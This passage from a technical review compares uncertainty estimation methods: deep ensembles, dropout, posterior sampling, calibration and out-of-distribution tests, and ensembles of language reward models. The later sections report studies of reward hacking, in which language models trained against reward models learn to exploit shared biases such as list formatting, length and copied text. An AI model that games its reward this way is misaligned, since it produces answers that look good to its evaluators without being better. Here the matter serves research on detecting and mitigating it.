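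Combining dropout with several training runs improved both measures. Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, likewise found that ensembles of dropout networks came closer to the sampled posterior than plain deep ensembles did on the CIFAR datasets.

The two tables are not directly comparable, as the difference in accuracy between their single networks shows. Izmailov and colleagues trained on 40,960 of the 50,000 images and used no flipped or cropped copies, because random alterations make it unclear what the probability of the training data means. Seligmann and colleagues probably used altered copies. If so, they measured how closely networks trained in the usual way match a posterior for a different training setup.

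Seligmann and colleagues also mention the criticism that the chains agree too little with one another for the samples to represent the posterior faithfully. At 94 per cent agreement, one chain and the other two predicted different classes for about one image in 17, a large share when the methods under test differ by one or two percentage points. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe the samples as a gold-standard reference in their 2026 survey.

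### A competition to match the posterior

A NeurIPS 2021 competition scored entries by how closely they matched samples of this kind. According to its website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), one track used only CIFAR-10, while the other added medical images and regression problems with gaps in the training data. Entrants had to use a prescribed network for each dataset, since the posterior depends on the network's design.

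The organisers' paper, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), reports hundreds of submissions. All the winning entries covered several separate solutions instead of exploring around one. The team that won both tracks trained several networks independently and fitted a normal distribution around each, using an early version of the method in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024).

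The result supports the view that an approximation should include different solutions, as deep ensembles do, and also some of the region around each. But Seligmann and colleagues point out that competitors tune their entries heavily for the tasks, so the ranking is a poor guide to how the methods perform elsewhere. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, an ensemble built with a version of the winning method tied for the lowest total variation, at 0.107, but its accuracy of 88.1 per cent was lower than that of a single ordinary network.

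### When a faithful posterior predicts worse

Methods that are closer to the posterior can also be less well calibrated. In tests by Seligmann and colleagues, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 9.9 percentage points for the SWAG ensemble, 6.9 for the sampled posterior and 1.0 for the plain deep ensemble. But when Izmailov and colleagues trained every method on the same unaltered images, the sampled posterior was more accurate than the deep ensemble. So exact sampling can help, though a better training recipe may help more.

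Izmailov and colleagues were most surprised by the results on CIFAR-10 test images that had been corrupted, for example by blur or noise. One chain of the sampled posterior classified 70.9 per cent of them correctly, about the same as a single network (71.0 per cent). The deep ensemble got 77.0 per cent right and the simplest stochastic-gradient sampler 78.8 per cent. The best sampler matched the posterior more closely than the simplest one on these images but was less accurate, at 76.4 per cent.

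They looked for the cause using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Networks sampled from the posterior fit the training data less well than ordinarily trained networks. Averaging many of them makes up for this on clean digits but not on noisy ones. At one high noise level, ordinary training gave nearly 60 per cent accuracy and a single posterior sample only about 20 per cent. The gap disappeared when they raised the posterior density to the power of 1,000, which concentrates it on the weight settings that fit best. The resulting distribution is no longer the posterior, so the improvement came from departing from it.

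The prior can also cause trouble on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a temperature model has an input for snow depth, which was zero on every training day. The data contain no information about that input's weight, so the weight is as uncertain in the posterior as it was in the prior. With a prior variance of 0.2, a reading of 10 adds 10² × 0.2 = 20 to the variance of a linear model's forecast. Ordinary training with weight decay would shrink the weight towards zero, so snow depth would have almost no effect on the forecast of any ensemble member. The extra variance is useful if snow affects the temperature, but if the reading comes from a faulty sensor, ignoring it gives better forecasts.

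The prior seems to matter less on familiar inputs. Three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent on the film reviews. Exact sampling also cannot correct a network design that cannot represent the truth, and neither the posterior's spread nor an ensemble's shows the resulting bias.

Closeness to a posterior shows how well a method approximates Bayesian inference for one prior and one network. It indicates better predictions only if that prior and network suit the problem. Izmailov and colleagues even suggest that when approximate Bayesian methods do well on corrupted images, that may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly.

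### Problems where the prior is right

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by generating the problems themselves. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) drew a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units and used its output as the true class probabilities for two-dimensional inputs. They then trained each method on between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples, at three levels of noise. Exact Bayesian inference, with the distribution of random networks as its prior, would give the best possible average score. Researchers can therefore use a method's average score to judge how close it comes to the right posterior without sampling that posterior.

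The score is the average log ratio of the test labels' true probability to the probability the method assigns them, so lower is better. Osband and colleagues computed it for one input at a time and for joint predictions on ten inputs.

| Method | One input | Ten inputs jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational inference | 0.129 | 1.375 |
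| Ensemble with random priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout and deep ensembles were no better than one well-tuned network on single inputs. They improved on it by only 1 or 2 per cent on joint predictions, while the sampler improved on it by 31 per cent. The members of the plain ensemble had similar boundaries between the classes, so the ensemble could not represent the possibility that several of its predictions might be wrong together. The CIFAR-10 comparisons could not have revealed this weakness, because they scored one image at a time.

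The ensemble with random priors achieved about 84 per cent of the sampler's improvement with far less computation. But its random functions came from the same distribution as the true function, an advantage that practitioners lack. This advantage cannot explain the whole gain, because Dwaracherla and colleagues also found a large benefit on CIFAR-10, where nobody knows the true prior. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports still better joint predictions on the testbed, with less computation, from attaching a small extra network to a single ordinary one.

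Better joint scores were also associated with better decisions. Osband and colleagues had each method choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards, leaving out the sampler because it was too slow. Over 50,000 choices, the reward a method lost was strongly correlated with its joint score but not significantly correlated with its single-input score. The pattern held when they changed the width of the random networks and the type of unit. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the testbed as a sanity check consisting of small, artificial tasks. A poor joint score there is a reason to doubt a method, but a good one does not guarantee success on real data, where the prior may be wrong.

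## Compared on corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can observe a model's true epistemic uncertainty at an input, and researchers can rarely estimate it by retraining on fresh data or sampling the posterior carefully. Most published comparisons therefore use a proxy. Researchers train networks on ordinary data, test them on inputs that are probably harder, and check whether the estimated uncertainty rises.

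Some of these tests use corrupted inputs, such as blurred or noisy photographs. Each input still belongs to one of the known classes, so researchers can compare the predicted probabilities with the correct labels. Other tests use out-of-distribution inputs, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. None of the classifier's labels is correct for these inputs, so researchers can only check whether the uncertainty is higher than on familiar inputs.

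### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence, the probability given to the predicted class, and accuracy. The gap is measured within groups of predictions with similar confidence, and each group is weighted by its size. Suppose 60 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and 80 per cent of them are right, while another 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 65 per cent are right. The error is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

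A useless classifier can have a calibration error of zero, for example by giving each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 on every image. The Brier score avoids this problem because it is a proper score. It sums the squared differences between each class's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The useless classifier scores 0.90 on every image, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 score 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.14 if the second is.

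The usual measure of how well uncertainty separates out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Calibration error and the Brier score depend only on the averaged prediction, so an ensemble can do well on both even if the spread of its members is wrong. AUROC can be computed from any score, including mutual information, but it depends only on how the score ranks the inputs, not on the size of the spread.

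### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and fog, each at five levels of severity. Each deep ensemble had ten networks, and dropout used 128 forward passes.

The comparison also included temperature scaling, which corrects a single trained network by dividing all its logits by one number. Researchers choose the number that gives the best predicted probabilities on ordinary validation data. A number above 1 makes the network less confident without changing the predicted class.

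The table summarises the results over all the corrupted test sets, and lower values are better throughout. The upper quartile is the value that a quarter of those sets exceeded, so it reflects the results on the harder corruptions.

| Dataset and measure | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
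| CIFAR-10, median calibration error | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper-quartile calibration error | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, median calibration error | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper-quartile calibration error | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

The deep ensemble had the best Brier score on both datasets, and its advantage in calibration was largest on the harder corruptions. Temperature scaling calibrated the network well on ordinary test images but left it overconfident on badly corrupted ones, so good calibration on familiar data is weak evidence of good calibration on other data.

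Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling on these images. Their figures support this for calibration, but dropout's Brier score on ImageNet was worse than that of an uncorrected single network. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies better but separated the classes less well. Dropout's placement also mattered. With dropout only before the last layer, the median calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.136, slightly worse than with no dropout.

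The ranking changed on some other data. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones. In 37 million records of online advertisements, the researchers replaced some categories at random. The ensemble usually had the best Brier score, but dropout did better when they replaced more than 60 per cent of them. The ensemble's median calibration error on these records, 0.100, was no better than a single network's 0.097.

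In a test on DNA, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were also given sequences from 60 others. Ensembles did best, but the predictions they made with at least 90 per cent confidence were still correct less than 65 per cent of the time.

### Trained on simulated streets, tested on real ones

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2019), in *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision*, extended the comparison to regression and segmentation. The regression task was to estimate the distance to every point in a street scene from a photograph and a few laser measurements, and the segmentation task was to label every pixel as road, car and so on. They trained the networks only on computer-generated scenes and tested them on photographs of real streets.

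They compared the ranking of pixels by uncertainty with their ranking by actual error. A method can score perfectly on this comparison while understating every uncertainty by the same factor, so they also measured calibration. For distances, they checked whether intervals at each confidence level contained the true distance as often as that level implies.

Ensembles did better than dropout on both measures and both tasks. For distances, calibration improved steadily with more ensemble members but worsened with more dropout passes. For labelling, the ensemble went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident as it grew, while dropout stayed somewhat overconfident.

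Gustafsson and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 on both street tasks and acknowledge that careful tuning might close the gap on particular tasks. They also evaluated total predictive uncertainty, which includes the learned noise, so their results do not show how well disagreement alone tracks what the networks have not learned.

### Averaging lowers confidence

Much of the ensemble's advantage in calibration comes from averaging overconfident predictions. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed this with a simple measure of overconfidence for two classes. It is the mean squared error of the predicted probability p minus the average of p(1 − p), which is the error one would expect if p were correct. It is zero for a calibrated model and negative for an underconfident one. For an ensemble,

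overconfidence of the average = average overconfidence of the members − 2 × (average variance of their predictions)

If the members are calibrated and their variance averages 0.01, the ensemble scores −0.02, which means it is underconfident. Averaging improves calibration only when the members are overconfident enough to offset this reduction in the score.

This test used the full CIFAR-100 training set. Some networks in the table had temperature scaling applied before averaging, while in the last row it was applied once, after averaging.

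| Prediction | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 0.098 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.308 |
| Single network, calibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of calibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, calibrated after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.303 |

The ensemble was better calibrated than an uncorrected network but less well calibrated than a corrected one. Averaging networks that were already calibrated raised the calibration error from 0.021 to 0.132. The ensemble still had a clearly better Brier score because it classified more images correctly.

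Calibrating after averaging can also help on corrupted images. In another test, the networks trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On noisy test images, the calibration error was 0.066 for a single network and 0.151 for the plain ensemble. Fitting one temperature to the averaged predictions reduced the ensemble's error to 0.017. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling often fails under corruption, so this result for one kind of noise may not extend to others.

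Another option is to apply one shared temperature to every member, chosen to calibrate the averaged prediction. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well as calibrating after averaging, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms their finding.

They also report that calibrating the average widened the gap in median entropy between familiar images and images of unfamiliar classes from 0.359 to 0.521. This is weaker evidence of better detection, because changing the temperature stretches the scale of the entropies, and a gap between medians does not show how much the two groups overlap.

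### Discarding the most uncertain images

Gruber and Buettner's discarding experiment tests disagreement more directly. A single network classified the images, and an ensemble of ten was used only to decide which images to discard, so the ensemble could not benefit from its higher accuracy.

In one experiment, a threshold on Bregman Information was set to discard a chosen share of ordinary validation images, then applied to corrupted images. For accuracy on the accepted images from severely corrupted CIFAR-10 to match accuracy on ordinary validation data, the threshold had to discard about 7 per cent of ordinary images. A threshold on the single network's confidence had to discard about 14 per cent.

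Using disagreement therefore halved the number of ordinary images lost. But the test compared ten networks with one, and it did not include the confidence of the ensemble's averaged prediction. Using that confidence might have given some of the same benefit without measuring disagreement.

On ImageNet, Gruber and Buettner estimated Bregman Information either from ten separately trained networks or from 20 randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image passed through one network. At strict thresholds, accuracy on accepted images depended less on the type and severity of corruption when either estimate was used to select them than when plain confidence was used. They did not rank the two estimates. Augmentation gave this result even though its spread covers neither the seed variance nor the data variance. A network may still become more sensitive to crops and flips when noise or blur hides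 the features it relies on. Gruber and Buettner describe their approximations as preliminary and leave a comparison with the best existing methods to later work.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argued that a single larger network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. They began by splitting the ensemble's uncertainty into two terms:

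uncertainty of the average = average uncertainty of the members + variance of the members

Here uncertainty means 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. In the earlier example, four members gave the first class probabilities of 0.05, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95. Each member has an uncertainty of 0.095, the variance across members summed over both classes is 0.405, and the average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5.

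Abe and colleagues compared disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar images, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar test sets. But among inputs with the same average member uncertainty, the variance of their predictions was nearly identical on familiar and unfamiliar images, so disagreement added little information about unfamiliarity beyond the members' own uncertainty. They also showed that exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, gives a higher variance on unfamiliar inputs even after controlling for noise.

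The unfamiliar images were corrupted or came from other collections, but all belonged to the classes in the training data. The result therefore provides little evidence about images of new classes. It is also a comparison of averages, so disagreement could still help to rank individual images, as it seems to have done in the discarding experiment.

An ensemble of four small networks and a single wider network had almost the same overall quality, with Brier scores of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and about 0.210 on a newer set of similar images. Both did better than a single small network on mostly the same images. The correlation between their improvements on each image was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one.

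Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement among ensemble members indicates how much a larger model would improve the prediction, and advise caution in treating it as epistemic uncertainty. But epistemic uncertainty includes any uncertainty a better model could remove. So if disagreement shows where a larger network would do better, it measures part of epistemic uncertainty, even though a single network could achieve the same improvement.

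One study plotted performance on ordinary images against performance on unfamiliar ones, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, loss, Brier score and one measure of calibration. Ensembles that did better on corrupted images did about as well as their performance on ordinary images would predict. Dropout and ensembles of mixed designs also gave no extra robustness.

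This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in their networks' layers and saw no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. The findings are compatible because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with larger networks that performed equally well on ordinary images, and widening a network may not be enough to achieve that. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are not always straightforward to train, and they still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions. The choice then depends largely on how much computation each option needs.

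### Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a separate task

Using out-of-distribution detection as a proxy has a more basic problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is correct, whereas detection is about whether the input came from the same source as the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

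A network can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are familiar but have no single correct label, so networks are often uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these photographs from images of unknown classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested the usual scores computed from one network's outputs across 14 ImageNet classifiers. With thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, more than 60 per cent of out-of-distribution images were also accepted on average.

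They argue that restricting the score to epistemic uncertainty does not solve the problem. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior would concentrate on one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but out-of-distribution inputs would still exist. To illustrate this, they fitted an approximate posterior to the last layer of a three-class image classifier. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse.

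The argument assumes that familiar data can determine every weight. This isn't true of the earlier temperature model, whose training days never had snow. Even a million days without snow would leave a Bayesian model uncertain about a day with snow. Li and colleagues' example used only a linear layer on fixed features, where familiar images probably do determine most of the weights. Their concern applies more strongly to an ordinary deep ensemble, because its members would all learn to ignore snow depth.

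Designers try to build networks whose answers do not change when an image is slightly blurred or shifted. If a network still classifies blurred photographs reliably, its uncertainty need not rise, and a test that rewards higher uncertainty on corrupted images would penalise it for being robust. Calibration tests like those of Ovadia and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare confidence with accuracy, so confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does.

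Training a network to detect unfamiliar inputs can make its predictions worse. Li and colleagues trained one network to be uncertain about an extra set of unrelated images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10 per cent. A good AUROC is therefore useful evidence that a method can detect the kind of input tested, but weak evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty correctly.

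### Results from 2025 and 2026

Deep ensembles are still the usual standard, although modified versions, such as those by Wang, Faza and colleagues, can detect out-of-distribution inputs better. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the gold standard. They also give a top rating for out-of-distribution detection to some methods that need only one network and one pass. These methods measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training examples.

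Such distances can also fail. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common distance measure to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

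## Large pretrained models, whose copies share most of their training

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, called a token, from the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Pretraining costs too much to repeat just to see how the predictions would change, so an ensemble of language models usually consists of copies of one pretrained model that differ only in their fine-tuning.

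The law of total variance shows what such an ensemble leaves out. Let P stand for everything random in pretraining, including the choice of text and the seed, and F for everything random in fine-tuning. Then

total variance = variance over P of (average over F) + average over P of (variance over F)

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can be used to estimate only the variance among such copies, and only for that model. Suppose two copies of one pretrained model score an answer 1.0 and 1.4, and two copies of another score it 3.0 and 3.4. The variance within each pair is 0.04, the variance between the pair averages is 1, and the total is 1.04. A team with only the first pretrained model would measure about 4 per cent of the total variance, however many copies it fine-tuned.

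### Reward models

Much of the evidence comes from reward models, which score the answers of another language model. Developers usually make one by replacing a language model's last layer with a layer that outputs a single number. They then fine-tune it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, assuming that

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = sigmoid(score of A − score of B)

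A lead of 2 points, for example, gives a probability of 0.88. Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Both procedures select for high scores, so they tend to find answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking or overoptimisation. If several reward models overrate different answers, their disagreement could serve as a warning.

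Disagreement between raw scores can also be meaningless. One reward model might score two answers 1 and 3 while another scores them 11 and 13. Both imply the same preference, yet the variance of the scores for each answer is 25. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

### Ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning

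In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member from the same pretrained model, which had 417 million parameters in the main experiments. The members differed in the initial weights of the new last layer and in their training data. For each member, they weighted each comparison between two summaries by 0 or 2, with equal probability. These data weights have a variance of 1, about the same as in Efron's bootstrap.

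Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble to choose its own training data, adding one of 16 random comparisons at each step until it had 4,096. Choosing the comparison with the most disagreement was no better than choosing at random. To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth, so they could compute the ensemble's error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised it slightly, but not significantly. They suspected that shared pretraining made the members too similar, but did not test this by varying the pretraining.

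Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more successful with members that differed even less. Their five reward models shared pretraining and all fine-tuning data, and differed only in the last layer's initial weights and the order of the data. A much larger reward model, used in place of human judgement, labelled the training comparisons and scored the final answers.

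They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five members give one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, and all give another answer 3.5. The averages are 4 and 3.5, so averaging selects the first answer, but only because one member scored it 8. The lowest scores are 3 and 3.5, and subtracting half the variance from the averages gives 2 and 3.5, so both cautious rules select the second answer.

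In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles improved the final score by up to about 30 per cent over a single reward model. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, the improvement reached about 75 per cent. With these labels, averaging eventually selected worse answers as n grew, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

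The two studies are compatible, because an ensemble can stop one member's mistake from deciding the result even if disagreement among its members is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. Ensembling probably also handles random label errors well, since members can fit them differently, but systematic habits in how people judge answers would affect every member in the same way.

### Varying the pretraining as well

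To test the suspicion about pretraining, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with different initial weights and different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, with standard deviations of about 1 percentage point or less, but they diverged on answers selected for high scores. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Reward models that shared their pretraining with the one used for selection also scored the selected answers too high.

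The researchers then compared ensembles of five reward models. In one summarisation test, they used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected summary was better than one from the original language model. The win rate was 85.3 per cent with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0 per cent with one that varied the pretraining. More than half of the improvement therefore came from varying the pretraining, which an ensemble of copies of one pretrained model cannot do. The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. An evaluation using a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons also found the ensembles better than single reward models, but it detected more reward hacking.

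### Errors that every member shares

Even the ensembles with varied pretraining did not prevent reward hacking. About 8 per cent of the answers in the comparisons used to train one set of reward models were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the trained model's answers were lists. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more of the original text, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the ensemble members all rewarded these patterns, so the shared bias does not show up in the spread of their scores.

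In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that, for any set of judges, the scores alone cannot separate an answer's true quality from an error the judges share. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores can therefore be the same whether long answers really are better or every judge overrates length. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

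They also show how correlated errors limit an ensemble. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ,

variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

If five judges' errors each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, their average error has a variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error rises to 0.84 and the disagreement falls to 0.16. The second panel is much less reliable but looks more certain because its judges disagree less. Averaging its five judges reduces the variance only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

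The remaining error does more harm when the answer is selected from a larger set. If the errors are normally distributed and average zero, the selected answer is overrated on average by at most √(2v ln K), where v is the variance of the average error and K is the number of answers. With 64 answers, this limit is 1.3 for the independent judges and 2.6 for the correlated ones. An external measure of quality can reveal errors the judges share, but noise in that measure looks like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two external measures with independent noise can correct for this.

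### How sharing reduces the spread

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the effect of shared pretraining using small language models that read text one byte at a time. They copied each model partway through training and gave the copy the remaining data in a different order. They measured the spread of predictions with a quantity equal to Bregman Information, which they doubled for pairs because using only two members underestimates the spread.

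The table shows how much spread remained at the end of training, as a percentage of the spread between two models trained separately from the start.

| Share of training in common | 2.7 million parameters | 21 million parameters | 170 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | 94% | 91% |
| 2.5% | 84% | 87% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 66% | 69% | 69% |
| 62.5% | 25% | 31% | 38% |

On a second collection of text, a simple formula fits the results:

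share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

Models that share half their training lose about 63 per cent of the spread, and extrapolating to 90 per cent shared training gives a loss of about 82 per cent. The formula fails near full sharing, because models that share all their training are identical and have no spread, but it predicts a loss of only 86 per cent. It is also a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning, which may be a tiny fraction of total training and uses different data. The exact percentages are uncertain because each model size had only one original model and one independent comparison model.

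Rewarding the copies for disagreeing did not help much. It raised the spread of their predictions to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its former level, but it also made the individual copies' predictions worse, which offset almost all the benefit of the extra spread.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also studied public language models, some released with several independent seeds. Larger models disagreed less, as large networks trained from scratch on other tasks also tend to do, but the avoidable error that pooling the models could not remove shrank faster. For one family trained on web text, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the spread by 31 per cent and the avoidable error that pooling cannot remove by 42 per cent. Disagreement between independently trained models would then reflect a growing share of the avoidable error. The size of that share depends on an uncertain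 estimate of how predictable the text is.

### Adapters, output heads and dropout

The usual substitute for a deep ensemble is a set of small additions to one frozen pretrained model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where W stays fixed and fine-tuning adjusts the thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent of the number in W. Each ensemble member has its own B and A, called an adapter.

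Adapters reduce the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on models that had completed 62.5 per cent of their training. The pairs had a quarter to a half of the spread of fully trainable copies started from the same point. Combined with the last row of the table, this gives adapter pairs roughly 6 to 19 per cent of the spread between independent models. Other researchers have reported good diversity from LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared them with fine-tuned copies of a shared model, which already lack the variance from pretraining. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains adapters that interact during fine-tuning, although they still share one frozen model.

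Ensemble members share nearly all their weights when only the last layer is trained. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that are linear functions of the same 2,048 features from one frozen language model, with 20,480 trainable weights in total. If two answers have the same features, each of the ten models must score them equally, so the models cannot disagree about any difference that the frozen model fails to represent. In an earlier test, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three such output layers resisted overoptimisation about as well as three full reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another comparison in which LoRA ensembles did better than linear output layers.

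*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four reward model designs under the same conditions: LoRA ensembles, ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen model, a Bayesian last layer, and Monte Carlo dropout. The reward models were trained on about 62,000 comparisons, with further tests on two other datasets. The base language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for the LoRA and dropout versions. No method was best throughout. For the two model sizes examined in detail, every method's predicted preferences had a calibration error below 0.1.

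The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two designs with a frozen model improved considerably when that model had already been trained on about 26 million other comparisons. When they started from a general language model, LoRA and dropout did better. A specialised starting model can therefore improve predictions, but all the members share any mistakes it learned from those comparisons. Those mistakes will not show up as disagreement between members, and the tests in *RewardUQ* do not measure how much variability is missing.

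The dropout in that comparison acts just before the output layer, so earlier layers compute the same values on every pass. Dropout inside the adapters can affect earlier layers, but it usually changes only the BA part of W + BA. Suppose an input contributes 10 through the frozen weights and 0.5 through the adapter. At a dropout rate of 0.1, masking it only in the adapter gives a variance of 0.5² × 0.1/0.9 = 0.028, whereas masking the whole contribution would give 12.25. The spread depends on the size of the adapter's correction, so a model that fine-tuning has hardly changed will look certain even where its pretraining was inadequate. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) learns an approximate posterior over the adapter's components instead of using random masks. It reports better calibration without losing accuracy, but its posterior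 also covers only the adapter.

### Resampling the fine-tuning data

Bootstrapping the fine-tuning data adds the part of the data variance that comes from having collected one set of comparisons and not another. The pretraining text stays the same. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on its own resample. Their combined score guides the training of a language model, and their disagreement measures uncertainty. In the experiments, keeping the language model closer to a reference model during initial training made reward hacking worse when the model later continued to learn from the reward scores, which contradicts the assumption that staying close is safer.

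This shows that researchers still use resampling to study reward hacking, but it does not isolate the effect of resampling. Gleave and Irving tested that effect more directly and found no significant benefit.

### Rewording the prompt

A user can also keep the model fixed and vary the prompt, as test-time augmentation varies an image. A paraphrase should not change the correct answer, so different answers show sensitivity to wording. Their spread, like the spread across altered images, includes neither seed variance nor data variance. Gillis and Trappenberg group disagreement across prompts with disagreement across members and seeds, but only comparisons across members and seeds involve different trained models.

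Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, used a language model to judge pairs of answers. To reduce any preference for an answer's position, they showed it each pair in two prompts, one for each order, then drew eight verdicts per prompt and took a majority vote. If all eight verdicts favour whichever answer is shown first, the model looks completely certain in each order, but the 16 votes split evenly between the two answers. By the law of total variance, all the variance then lies between the prompts. If the votes instead split four to four in each order, the total variance is the same but all of it lies within the prompts.

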